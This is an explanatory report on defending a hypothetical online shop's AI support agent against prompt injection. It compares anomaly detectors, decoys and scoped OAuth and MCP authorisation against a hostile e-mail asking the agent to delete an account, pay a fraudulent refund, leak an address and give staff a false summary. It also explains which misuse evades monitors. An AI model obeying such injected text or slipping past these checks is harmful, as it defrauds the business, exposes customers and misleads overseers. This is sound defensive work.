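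At the shop, the trace of a normal session might show the agent opening an e-mail, looking up order 4417, refunding 35 euros and sending a confirmation. The detector scores the trace and flags the session if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold catches more hijacks but also flags more sessions that weren't hijacked. A flag may put the session in a queue for a person to review, hold back a single call, or suspend the agent.

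Many detectors score a session only after it has ended, which is enough for an audit or an investigation but too late to prevent harm in that session. If an evening review finds that the agent mailed a customer's address to an outsider, case (c), the shop learns whom to notify but cannot get the address back. Other detectors check each call before it runs. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) places these guardrails between the agent's proposed action and the tool, where they can still stop an irreversible action.

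Checking each call before it runs adds delay. Some monitors avoid this by inspecting the trace in parallel while the agent keeps working. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guiding coding agents, warns that a serious mistake can then become unrecoverable before the inspection finishes.

### Models trained on recorded sessions

One way to model normal behaviour is to train a classifier on past sessions. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, turned each session into a graph in which every tool call is a node. Links join consecutive calls, and also calls where the output of one reappears in the input of another. A sentence encoder, which is a small language model, converted the arguments and results into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Zavrak then trained a classifier on sessions labelled as harmless or attacked.

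Researchers usually measure such a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attacked session a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and ranking every attacked session above every harmless one gives an AUROC of 1.

When Zavrak's detector used only metadata, such as tool names and the length of responses, its AUROC was about 0.64. Adding the content raised this to about 0.89 or more, and a simpler classifier based on decision trees reached 0.975 with the same content. Metadata is a weak signal because these attacks mostly change what the calls contain rather than the pattern of calls.

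The metadata classifier at first had an AUROC of 0.898, with sessions divided at random between training and testing. The score was that high because both sets contained sessions from the same tasks, and the classifier could recognise a task from its tools. When the tasks were kept separate, the AUROC fell to 0.640. Even this lower score may partly reflect the classifier recognising a particular language model, because the harmless sessions came from eight models while all the attacks targeted a single one.

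### Rules over the order of calls

TraceAegis learns rules from past normal sessions. It sorts the tools into levels by which calls lead to which others. Tools on the same level can be called in any order. It then cuts each session into short chains that run down through the levels, and a language model summarises similar chains into a rule with conditions.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that directs patients to the right hospital department. From sessions about knee pain and arm pain, TraceAegis derives the rule that such symptoms lead to orthopaedics. It then checks whether each chain of calls in a new session has occurred before and, if so, whether the contents satisfy the rule's conditions. A session that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department uses a familiar chain of calls but fails the second check.

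The team tested TraceAegis on this agent and on one that files procurement requests, with 1,300 harmless and 300 abnormal sessions generated for each. In its best result on the clinic agent, TraceAegis caught 96.3% of the abnormal sessions, and 96.7% of its alerts were correct. It also caught 132 of 140 planted sequence anomalies in a red-team exercise at a technology company, where the target agent followed a fixed five-stage workflow. The paper gives no false-positive rate for that exercise.

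Such rules suit agents that do the same job the same way each time. The shop's detector could learn that an order lookup always comes before a refund, and it would flag a session that skips the lookup. It would miss the fraudulent refund in case (b), because that session would include the lookup.

A designer can also write rules about the order of actions directly, for instance that a payment needs an earlier approval. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested general rules of this type on AgentDojo and another benchmark, and found that the recorded sessions mostly lack approvals and timestamps. The rules therefore did little more than flag risky types of action, and a keyword list would have given the same results. The shop would also need to log approvals before it could enforce a rule that requires them.

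### A second model that checks the purpose

AlignmentCheck doesn't need past sessions. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an experimental part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of safeguards that Meta uses in production. A second language model receives the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and checks whether the latest action serves that request. In the paper's example, a travel-planning agent reads a poisoned review page and starts summarising the user's chat history to send to a stranger. Summarising private chats has nothing to do with planning a beach holiday, so AlignmentCheck should halt the agent before it sends anything.

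On Meta's own test, with either of two capable Llama models as the judge, AlignmentCheck caught over 80% of hijacks and flagged fewer than 4% of harmless sessions. Meta also applied it to recorded AgentDojo runs by ten models. The attack success rate fell from 17.6% to 2.9%, and to 1.75% with the PromptGuard classifier added. All these runs used one fixed attack text rather than an adaptive attacker.

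The share of completed user tasks fell from 47.7% to 43.1% with AlignmentCheck alone. A task counted as lost when AlignmentCheck flagged a harmless run that had succeeded, so the tool must have flagged nearly one in ten of those runs, well above the 4% on Meta's own test. The second model also takes time to reason about each step, and the paper reports much longer delays than with PromptGuard.

### Why most alerts can be false

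Suppose a detector catches 77% of hijacks and flags 19% of harmless sessions. Whether its alerts are useful also depends on how common hijacks are. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) examined this problem in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* by auditing eleven earlier evaluations and then running their own tests.

In the audited evaluations whose test data mixed harmless and abnormal sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases. None of the eleven varied that share, and only one tested its detector against attackers who adapt to it. Six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source. The auditors found the works through targeted searches up to September 2026 and note that they may have missed some. The audit includes the evaluations of TraceAegis, LlamaFirewall and Zavrak's detector.

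The share of sessions that contain a successful hijack is the prevalence, π. Recall is the share of hijacked sessions that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless sessions that it flags. Together these determine precision, the share of alerts that are true:

precision = (π × recall) ÷ (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR)

The top line counts true alerts, and the bottom line adds the false ones. Abbasi and colleagues trained a simple detector on the number of times the agent called each tool and on ten behavioural features, such as the length of the session and the variety of tools in it. At the chosen threshold, it had a recall of 0.771 and an FPR of 0.192. With 2% of sessions hijacked, the calculation is

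(0.02 × 0.771) ÷ (0.02 × 0.771 + 0.98 × 0.192) = 0.0154 ÷ 0.2036 = 0.076

So only about one alert in 13 comes from a hijacked session. The same detector has a respectable AUROC of 0.879. AUROC compares one hijacked session with one harmless session at a time, so it stays the same however rare hijacks are.

If one of the shop's 1,000 daily sessions is hijacked, the prevalence is 0.001:

(0.001 × 0.771) ÷ (0.001 × 0.771 + 0.999 × 0.192) = 0.00077 ÷ 0.19258 = 0.004

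The detector would raise about 192 false alerts a day and, on roughly three days in four, one true alert. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the false ones alone take 16 hours of staff time a day. People who find nothing wrong in hundreds of alerts in a row will probably stop reading them closely, and may then dismiss the true one.

At this prevalence and recall, the detector would need a false-positive rate below 0.08%, or less than one false alert a day, for half of its alerts to be true. The best TraceAegis result is also far above that rate. About half of the TraceAegis test set was abnormal, so the recall and precision imply a false-positive rate of about 3.3%, or 33 false alerts a day at the shop.

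Precision also depends on the kind of harmless sessions the detector has to screen. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 0.117 when all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 0.039 when they are all hard negatives. A support agent gets plenty of odd but honest requests, such as a customer asking for three orders to be refunded to a new card, so the shop's precision could easily be lower than the average figure.

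These numbers come from AgentDrift, a synthetic benchmark of 12,536 sessions in e-mail, banking, web, coding and medical settings. Abbasi and colleagues also used recorded AgentDojo runs from five models, 2,294 with a successful hijack and 392 without an attack. On AgentDrift, a small neural network that reads the sequence of calls beat the simple detector, with a recall of 0.682 and a false-positive rate of 0.045. Its precision at 2% prevalence was 0.238, and the shop would still get 45 false alerts a day.

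### Tools the detector has never met

The shop will change its agent, perhaps by adding a tool for requesting a delivery photograph from the courier. A detector trained on last year's sessions has no data on that tool. To measure the effect of unfamiliar tools, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on all the tool names, then hid a growing share of the names from them.

When every tool was familiar, the sequence detector had an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.879 for the simple detector and 0.830 for a version of the simple detector without tool counts. The order reversed when every tool was unfamiliar. The sequence detector fell to 0.674 and the simple detector to 0.787, while the version without tool counts, which never used tool names, stayed at 0.830. The rankings crossed when roughly half the tool calls involved familiar tools.

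The reversal happened because training had never included an unknown tool, so the sequence detector's slot for unknown tools had never been adjusted. That slot made harmless sessions score more like attacks. The detector's false-positive rate rose from 0.045 to 0.737, and the simple detector's rose from 0.192 to 0.657. If the shop replaced all its tools at once and kept the old threshold, it might have to review most of its sessions.

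Abbasi and colleagues largely repaired the sequence detector by hiding a random fifth of the tool names during training, so that it learned to work without them. Its AUROC then fell only to 0.794 with every tool hidden, and its FPR stayed between 0.053 and 0.070. Thresholds can also fail for other reasons. A detector based on sentence encodings, which can process a new tool's name like any other text, still needed different thresholds in some new settings. AgentDrift's tests are also extreme, because its five settings share no tools, and a comparable test within AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the reversal. The shop should therefore expect to recheck its threshold after changing tools, but it cannot use these figures to estimate how large the problem will be.

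### Moving a detector to a second benchmark

Buying a detector that someone else trained is a larger change than adding a tool. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this by training five detectors on AgentDrift and testing them on AgentDojo. All five ranked the AgentDojo sessions about as well as guessing would, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. When the team trained the same types of detector on AgentDojo and tested them on other user tasks there, the AUROCs were between 0.741 and 0.996. This suggests that at least the better types could learn the task, but what they learned on AgentDrift did not transfer to AgentDojo.

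This is partly because both benchmarks contain text that gives the attacks away. Five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that only looks for those phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. In AgentDrift, different types of session came from different text templates, and even the token "2026" helped to tell harmless sessions from attacks. A detector can score almost perfectly on such data without learning how a hijacked agent behaves. The two benchmarks also differ in several other ways, including their tools and their definition of a successful attack, so the experiment cannot isolate one cause.

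AlignmentCheck did transfer. Abbasi and colleagues ran its published prompt on AgentDojo and got an AUROC of 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much newer commercial model. AlignmentCheck had not been trained on either benchmark, and its prompt shows the judge model the agent's actions without the tool results, so the judge never reads the injected text. It was probably closer to detecting whether an action serves the user, which is what matters. However, Meta had tested the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it for those tasks.

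Even a detector that ranks well needs a rule for when to raise an alert. AlignmentCheck's published rule is to flag the whole session if it flags any single step. The table gives Abbasi and colleagues' results, and the last column multiplies each false-positive rate (FPR) by the shop's 999 honest sessions a day to estimate daily false alarms.

| Detector | Benchmark | Recall | FPR | Precision with 2% hijacked | False alerts a day at the shop |
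|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple trained detector | AgentDrift | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.076 | 192 |
| Trained sequence detector | AgentDrift | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.238 | 45 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 0.847 | 0.221 | 0.073 | 221 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 0.900 | 0.173 | 0.096 | 173 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 0.874 | 0.313 | 0.054 | 313 |
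| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 0.883 | 0.038 | 0.320 | 38 |

At 2% prevalence, at least nine in ten of the open model's alerts would be false on either benchmark. The commercial model did much better on AgentDojo, but its precision there is uncertain (0.20 to 0.59) because there were few harmless sessions. On AgentDrift, it was the worst in the table. A stronger judge model therefore does not guarantee fewer false alarms, and the shop could not predict its own false-alarm rate from either benchmark.

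Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck on finished sessions and without PromptGuard, so the figures measure the performance of its prompt rather than of LlamaFirewall as Meta runs it. The study's attacker also did not adapt to the detectors. Features that an attacker can influence become weaker evidence once the attacker knows a detector relies on them. The table is therefore more likely to overstate than understate what these detectors would catch against a determined attacker.

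### Decoys that no honest task should touch

Decoys avoid much of the false-alarm problem because nobody has a legitimate reason to use them. Any contact is therefore suspicious, and detecting it doesn't require a statistical model of normal behaviour. *PHANTOM* (2026), a paper on generating decoys, lists four established types: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) adds fake storage areas, access roles and stored secrets in cloud systems, which cost almost nothing to set up.

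The shop could put an invented customer in its database, with an e-mail address it controls. No real order or complaint would lead the agent to that record. If a hijacked agent copied the customer list, it would copy this record too, and the log would show the access. Mail arriving at the invented customer's address would be a second warning, even if the shop had missed the log entry.

The false-positive rate depends on where the shop places the decoy. A legitimate request to count all customers in Vienna might also include the invented customer and trigger a false alarm. To avoid this, the shop would have to exclude the decoy from such reports or raise the alert only when its details appear in an outgoing message. A decoy also detects only attacks that access it. An attacker who asks for one real customer's address, as in case (c), may never access the decoy, and the refund in case (b) and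 the false summary in case (d) don't require access to it either.

Some designs put the decoy among the agent's tools instead. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) adds fake tools to the agent's list, so that a call to one signals an attack. The software has passed twenty unit tests, which check that the code works as intended, but the paper's benchmark comparisons do not include it. It is unclear how often an agent that is not under attack would call a fake tool by mistake.

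*APEX* (2026) uses decoys to stop an action before it takes effect. The decoys are unpredictable marked values, placed in content the agent will read but where no information is permitted to reach an action. If a marked value appears in a proposed action, the agent must have used information that the task did not allow, and APEX refuses the action. Its developers report an attack success rate of zero on five of six benchmarks, 0.56% on the sixth, and zero under their own adaptive attacks. The tested system also checks every action against a list of what the user authorised, so these results do not show how much the decoys contribute.

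Most evidence on decoys in live use against AI agents concerns outside attackers rather than hijacked internal agents. *Optional Traps* (2026) studies fake assets and a fake credential as a trap for AI agents that attack a network from outside, and notes that few studies compare decoys with an equally hardened system that has none. Such an attacker explores and tries whatever credentials it finds, whereas a support agent hijacked to issue a single refund has much less reason to explore.

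### When misuse looks normal

Some of the shop's four cases are much easier to detect than others. An attempt to delete an account, case (a), stands out because the agent never deletes accounts. Mailing a customer's address to an outsider may stand out if the agent normally writes only to the customer whose order it is handling. A rule could compare the recipient with the address on the order, but it would also flag honest customers who write from a second account.

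The fraudulent refund that would probably get past MELON also follows the usual pattern of calls, and AlignmentCheck would be judging a refund in a session about a refund request. Tuning the detector's threshold cannot help, because catching this refund would mean flagging a large share of honest ones.

The APEX developers explicitly exclude such cases. Their system covers actions that the task does not authorise and authorised actions that use information they should not. They leave harm from permitted actions that use permitted information to a separate, task-specific policy. For example, a user might authorise a reply based on an e-mail thread when the attacker controls the reply's content. The false summary in case (d) is another example.

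Comparing sessions can reveal some attacks that don't show up in a single trace. Forty 35-euro refunds in a week to newly opened accounts are unusual, even though each refund is ordinary on its own. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors score each session separately, so they would miss this pattern. Counting refunds across many sessions can catch it, but only after the shop has paid the first several, and a patient attacker can keep the count too low to raise an alert.

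### The first 30 days

Detectors that compare an agent with its own past behaviour first need a record of that behaviour. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Eric Johnson of the security training institute SANS and three AWS specialists. They advise companies to start with their highest-risk agents and collect at least 30 days of data before tuning the detection rules. Models of human users do not transfer to agents, because agents call tools in different sequences and at different speeds.

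This leaves the riskiest agents running with untuned detection for a month, when their developers know least about how they behave. During that month, the paper relies on a policy that refuses every tool call it does not expressly allow. The policy needs no baseline, so it works from the first day.

The training data may also contain attacks. The shop's agent handles 30,000 sessions in 30 days, so at one hijack per 1,000 sessions, about 30 would be hijacked. A detector trained on the whole month would learn to treat those as normal. The problem could persist in TraceAegis, because later data can add to the relations it has learned between tools but cannot remove any. Before training, a team would have to either review the sessions, at least those that moved money or sent data out, or leave out the ones that look doubtful.

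AWS's *Agentic security* recommends "living baselines" that adapt as agents evolve, and presents the company's own monitoring product, GuardDuty, as a way to get them. The results on unfamiliar tools show that some adaptation is necessary. But a baseline that updates itself can come to treat a slow rise in fraudulent refunds as normal, so someone should review changes before the detector accepts them. The AWS post gives no figures for false alarms or missed attacks.

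### Suspension, early signs and reconstruction

An agent can do a lot of harm while an alert waits in a queue. The SANS and AWS guidance therefore recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent when it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. To contain the agent, the system then revokes its credentials, ends its sessions, blocks outgoing traffic, disables its tools, preserves its state, restricts access to data and records more detail.

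False alarms limit how freely a company can use a circuit breaker. Connected to the simple trained detector, it would interrupt the shop's agent about 192 times a day without cause. If each alert suspended the entire agent, customer support would hardly function, and an attacker could shut it down by sending e-mails that trigger alerts. Suspending only the affected session would do less damage, but about 192 honest customers a day would still have to wait for a person. AWS proposes a tiered response that contains some behaviour immediately and leaves the rest to human judgement. Contact with a well-placed decoy is a reasonable trigger for automatic suspension. A moderately unusual sequence of calls is better handled by adding it to a review queue or delaying a payment for an hour.

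Logs are useful even without an accurate detector. David C expects that attackers will need to refine their attacks, and suggests watching for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack at an early stage. At the shop, even one refused attempt to delete an account deserves attention, and staff could block the sender before a better attempt arrives. But if the model does not act on the hostile text, there is no failed call, and staff could find the attempt only in a log of incoming e-mails.

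The SANS and AWS guidance calls for storing every prompt, tool call and response where nobody can alter them. After a successful attack, the shop can use these records to trace a refund back to the e-mail that triggered it, search for other sessions in which the agent read similar text, and list the payments to reverse and the customers to inform.

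## What does scoped authorisation allow and refuse?

An authorisation check compares each request with a list of permitted actions and refuses anything not on the list, whatever the agent has read. It therefore does not have to recognise an attack. How much this helps the online shop depends on which of the hostile e-mail's four requests are not on the list.

### One delegated request

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that party may do. In delegation, one party lets another use some of its rights. OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for delegation on the web, lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password.

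Suppose Mira, the shop's head of support, wants the agent to answer e-mails and pay refunds on her behalf. The agent's runtime sends her browser to an authorisation server, the system that issues credentials. She logs in, which authenticates her, and sees a page listing the permissions, or scopes, the agent would get. If she consents, the server sends back a one-time code, which the runtime exchanges for an access token. The runtime then attaches the token to each tool call. The model never needs to see the token, so a hostile e-mail cannot make the model reveal it.

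The token holds a set of claims, which are named pieces of information, and a digital signature that becomes invalid if anyone changes them. The support agent's token might contain these:

| Claim | Value | What the tool server checks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer (`iss`) | The shop's authorisation server | The issuer is the expected one, and the signature is valid |
| Subject (`sub`) | Mira | Her own rights cover the action |
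| Actor (`act`) | The support agent | This agent may act for her |
| Audience (`aud`) | The shop's tool server | The token is meant for this server |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 15 minutes after issue | That time has not passed |
| Scope (`scope`) | `mail:read`, `mail:send`, `orders:read`, `refunds:create` | The list includes the scope this call needs |

If any check fails, the tool server refuses the call. The checks are ordinary code and never involve the text of the customer's e-mail.

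Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns that agents carry tokens across many tools and networks, and that people leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. The post recommends protocols such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which tie a token to a secret key so that a thief can't use the token without the key. These protocols don't help against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent is still the token's rightful holder.

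### Recording both the user and the agent

Many people give the agent their own password instead of delegating access to it. If Mira did this, the shop's log would list a refund under her name whether she or the agent had issued it. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Chatbots* (2025) describes this impersonation as a gap in accountability that makes forensic investigation nearly impossible.

Token exchange, defined in the internet standard RFC 8693, gives a better record. The runtime presents Mira's token to the authorisation server and gets a new one for the agent's work. According to the software vendor Diagrid, this can be an impersonation token, which names only Mira, or a delegation token, which keeps her as the subject and names the agent in an `act` claim, so every service that receives it can identify both parties. According to Oleria's *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, Mira's original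 token can also carry a `may_act` claim listing the agents allowed to act for her, and the authorisation server refuses the exchange for any other agent.

When one agent passes work to another, nested `act` claims can record the whole chain. But *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a commentary from the access-control vendor Permit.io, notes that the last service in a chain often receives only the credential of the agent just before it. The user's original limits are lost unless the designers build the system to pass them on. If the shop's agent asked a separate logistics agent to redirect a parcel, the courier might see a valid request from the logistics agent and nothing about Mira. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is working on Transaction Tokens to carry that context and ensure that authority shrinks at each handover.

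Even a complete chain does not include the person who wrote the hostile e-mail. After a fraudulent refund, the shop would know from the chain that its agent had made the payment under Mira's authority, but it would need the trace to learn which text had prompted the payment.

### Tokens for one server and one action

A token that works everywhere is dangerous if any one service leaks or misuses it. Resource indicators (RFC 8707) let the runtime name the server it will call when it requests a token, and the authorisation server writes that name into the token's audience claim. Suppose the shop's agent also uses a courier's tracking server, and an intruder takes over that server. The intruder could collect the tokens the agent sends there but could not use them to issue refunds, because the shop's tool server would reject tokens whose audience claim names another server.

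The scope `refunds:create` doesn't specify an amount or an order number, and `mail:send` doesn't specify a recipient. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) replaces these scopes with a structured description of what the client wants to do, for example, to refund at most 35 euros on order 4417. The payment service must still compare each refund with that description, and someone must supply the correct order number and amount.

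### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that lets agents find and call tools on many servers. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out its authorisation rules. The 28 July revision was current in September, according to WorkOS's *What is MCP authorization?* (2026). The rules are optional, so a product can support MCP without checking any tokens. They cover servers that agents reach over the web. A tool server that communicates directly with an agent on the same machine should instead take its credentials from its environment.

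Where a server does implement the rules, the agent's software must name the target server whenever it requests a token, even if the authorisation server ignores the name. The tool server must reject any token issued for a different server and must not forward the agent's token to other services. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding would let callers get around controls such as rate limits, and would leave the next service with logs that show the wrong source.

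An agent that makes a call without a token receives a 401 error, which can list the scopes it needs. If its token is valid but lacks a scope, it should receive a 403 error that lists the missing scopes. Software acting for a user should then normally request a new token that combines the old scopes with the missing ones. This is called step-up authorisation.

Step-up matters when the shop's agent follows the hostile e-mail's instruction to delete a customer's account. The tool server refuses and returns the name of the scope that the deletion requires. The runtime may then request that scope automatically, and Mira sees a consent page. If she clicks "allow" to keep work moving, the second attempt succeeds. The refusal is final only if the authorisation server never issues that scope to this agent. Since each step-up keeps the earlier scopes, a long-running agent can also accumulate permissions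 it needed only once.

The July revision also deals with agents that use many authorisation servers. An attacker who controls one of those servers may get the agent's software to send that server a code issued by an honest one. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) now requires the software to check the issuer's name in a response, if the response includes one, before redeeming the code. Authorisation servers "should" include the name but do not yet have to, so the software cannot always make this check.

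Consent can fail too, in a version of Hardy's confused deputy problem. Some MCP servers act as go-betweens, connecting many agents to an outside service under a single fixed identity. Once the user approves that identity, the service records the approval in a cookie in the user's browser. An attacker can then register a new program with the go-between and send the user a link. When the user opens it, the service finds the cookie, skips the consent page and issues an authorisation code, which ends up with the attacker. MCP's guidance requires such go-betweens to get the user's consent for each program separately.

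These rules protect tokens and consent, but an attacker who sends the shop a hostile e-mail does not need to tamper with either. The agent still sends a valid token to the right server, as Mira intended.

### Work on agent identity

Standards bodies are still deciding how to identify agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, outlined a possible NIST project that would apply existing standards to agents inside companies. Candidate standards include OAuth and SPIFFE, a framework that gives running software its own cryptographic identity. The paper leaves basic questions open, including how to limit an agent to the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions. It received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

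There is more agreement on the general direction. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) reviewed responses to a separate NIST request and found that companies such as Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare wanted each agent to have its own verifiable credentials, scoped authorisation and access that systems can revoke at machine speed. Several of these companies sell identity or security products, so their agreement is not independent evidence that such measures work.

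In October 2025, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues. The white paper lists unsolved problems, including agents that delegate to other agents and agents that act for several users at once. NHI Mgmt Group reports that a draft OAuth extension at the IETF would let a user delegate explicitly to a named agent. NIST notes that, for consumer products, work on binding an agent's credentials to a person's identity is still at an early stage. A company often cannot tell a customer from an agent that has the customer's password.

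### Applying the user's permissions before the model reads anything

An agent with its own broad account can read everything that any of its users might ask for. Suppose the shop builds a second agent to answer questions from staff, and a warehouse worker asks what a colleague earns. The agent's search finds the payroll file and puts it in the model's context. The only remaining protection for the salary is a sentence in the system prompt that tells the model to respect each person's access rights.

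SANS and AWS advise against this design. According to Help Net Security, they recommend that companies apply the user's permissions when the agent retrieves data, through their existing access system, and filter the results before they reach the model. Since the worker cannot open the payroll file in the ordinary staff software, the agent's search on the worker's behalf should not return it either. The model then cannot disclose the file, however the request is worded, because it never received it.

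The amount of protection depends on whose permissions apply. Mira is allowed to look up every order, so an agent limited to her rights can still read every customer's address. Limiting each lookup to the customer who wrote the e-mail would protect customers much better, because the hostile request for another customer's address (c) would then return nothing. But the shop would first have to authenticate the customer, and the sender's address on an e-mail is easy to forge. A contact form behind the customer's login would be more reliable.

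Filtering does not make the remaining text safe. A document that the user is entitled to read can still contain an injection, which can make the agent misuse any other data in the same context. Booth and colleagues raise a harder problem. An agent can combine records that a user is allowed to see individually into a result that the user may not be entitled to see.

### Roles, attributes and relationships

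The access system needs rules for who may do what. Role-based rules attach permissions to a job, so everyone in the role "support" may read orders and pay refunds. Attribute-based rules check facts about the request, such as whether the amount is under 100 euros and the order is less than 30 days old. Relationship-based rules check links between people and things, such as whether the customer who wrote the e-mail placed the order, before permitting a lookup.

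Auth0's *Access Control in the Era of AI Agents* describes the problems agents cause for role-based, attribute-based and relationship-based access control. An agent may need to read at one moment and write at the next, which tempts teams to create a single role with too many permissions. Attributes can be lost when the agent runs in short-lived containers that keep no information between calls. Relationship checks have to finish within tens of milliseconds, because an agent may make dozens of calls for a single request. Auth0 sells a fine-grained authorisation product and gives no measurements, but the problems are plausible.

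For the shop, a relationship rule would help most. A role alone would let the agent look up any customer, and an attribute rule about amounts would not apply to addresses. The fraudulent refund would satisfy all three kinds of rule, because the attacker did place the order, and it was recent and under 100 euros.

### The four requests against the token

The table compares Mira's token, as it stands, with a stricter version that limits order lookups and refunds to the authenticated customer's own orders.

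| Request in the hostile e-mail | Scope it needs | Mira's token | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Delete a customer's account | `accounts:delete` | Refused | Refused |
| (b) Refund the attacker's own order | `refunds:create` | Allowed | Allowed |
| (c) Mail another customer's address to an outsider | `orders:read` and `mail:send` | Allowed | Refused at the lookup |
| (d) Give staff a false summary | None beyond `mail:read` | Allowed | Allowed |

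The deletion fails however persuasive the e-mail is. Even if the attacker convinces the model that the customer has died or that a court has ordered the deletion, the tool server rejects every call because the scope claim doesn't include `accounts:delete`. No runtime defence or anomaly detector described so far offers this much certainty, though it depends on the authorisation server refusing any step-up request for that scope.

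The refund is a case of in-scope misuse. An honest customer asks for 35 euros back on order 4417 because a lamp arrived broken, and the attacker asks for 35 euros back on order 9120, although that lamp arrived in perfect condition. The issuer, subject, actor, audience and scope are the same for both calls, and neither token has expired. The order numbers differ, but both are genuine. Only the condition of the lamp separates the fraud from the honest claim, and the tool server has no information about it.

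Adding a field for the reason would not solve this, because the shop's agent would take the reason from the e-mail and the fraudulent call would arrive with "item broken" filled in. Booth and colleagues ask how an agent might convey the intent behind an action, which could still be useful for audits.

Authorisation still affects how much the attacker can take. The shop's 100-euro ceiling limits the loss from each refund, although twenty successful e-mails could cost up to 2,000 euros. If the shop removed `refunds:create` from the token and had staff approve refunds, the agent could no longer pay the attacker directly. Staff would then rely on the agent's summaries, so a false summary (d) could lead them to approve the attacker's refund.

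The address leak needs two permissions, reading orders and sending e-mail. Reading orders alone exposes nothing to outsiders, and sending e-mail exposes nothing if the agent has read nothing private. The two are dangerous together, but the token grants both and cannot restrict their combination. Limiting the lookup to the sender's own orders would help, as would having an enforcing proxy check the recipient of every e-mail.

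### Why teams grant too much

Least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its work requires, is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary app. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare agents with Android apps. An app's developer knows what the app does and can choose its permissions in advance, and others can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no fixed program, only a task in ordinary language. In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. The right policy, which nobody could have written before the user gave the task, would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else in GitLab.

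A team that must set permissions in advance will usually grant enough to cover every task it can imagine. Haste also leads to broad access. NIST's Fisher and Galluzzo observe that a long-lived API key, a fixed password for a program, is often the quickest way to get a prototype working, and such keys give access to everything a service offers. Switching to modern tokens does not solve the problem by itself, because roles tend to gain permissions over time.

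MCP's defaults can add to this. If a tool server does not specify which scopes a call needs, the agent's software requests every scope the server advertises. The rationale in the guidance is that general-purpose software cannot judge which scopes it needs, and that the user can decide on the consent page. The advertised list is supposed to be minimal, but the same guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server does this, a user would face a long list of permissions for a simple task and have to accept them all or give up.

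Fisher and Galluzzo give no figures for how many deployed agents have excessive permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues offer indirect evidence from eleven attacks on real agent products, including Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code. They identify violations of least privilege in fewer than half of the attacks, and insecure information flow, where data reaches a place it should not, in most. They chose the attacks to illustrate different weaknesses, so the proportions do not describe agents in general. Still, the cases suggest that many attacks would remain possible after excess permissions were removed.

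The shop can look for excess permissions by comparing the scopes it has granted with those used in a month of traces. Suppose the token also included `orders:write`, and no call in 30,000 sessions had used it. The shop could remove that scope and let staff handle the rare case that needs it. This method finds only unused permissions, so it would not identify `refunds:create` as a problem, because legitimate sessions use it every day.

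An agent may also be able to reach credentials other than its token. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may find orphaned credentials, left behind by other programs, and use them to gain more access. For example, a narrow token offers little protection if the server holds an administrator's password in a file the agent can read.

### What short lifetimes and per-task grants cost

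A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen token. FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization* compares a token that lasts 24 hours with one that lasts five minutes. Each renewal is also a chance to check whether the user still has the same rights. But a hijacked agent can pay a fraudulent refund seconds after reading a malicious e-mail, before either token would expire.

Short token lifetimes make the agent depend on the authorisation server. If that server fails, the shop's agent stops working within 15 minutes. Some tasks also outlast the token, such as waiting two days for a courier's reply. The agent then needs a way to renew its access while Mira is away, and the credential it uses to do so is another long-lived one to protect.

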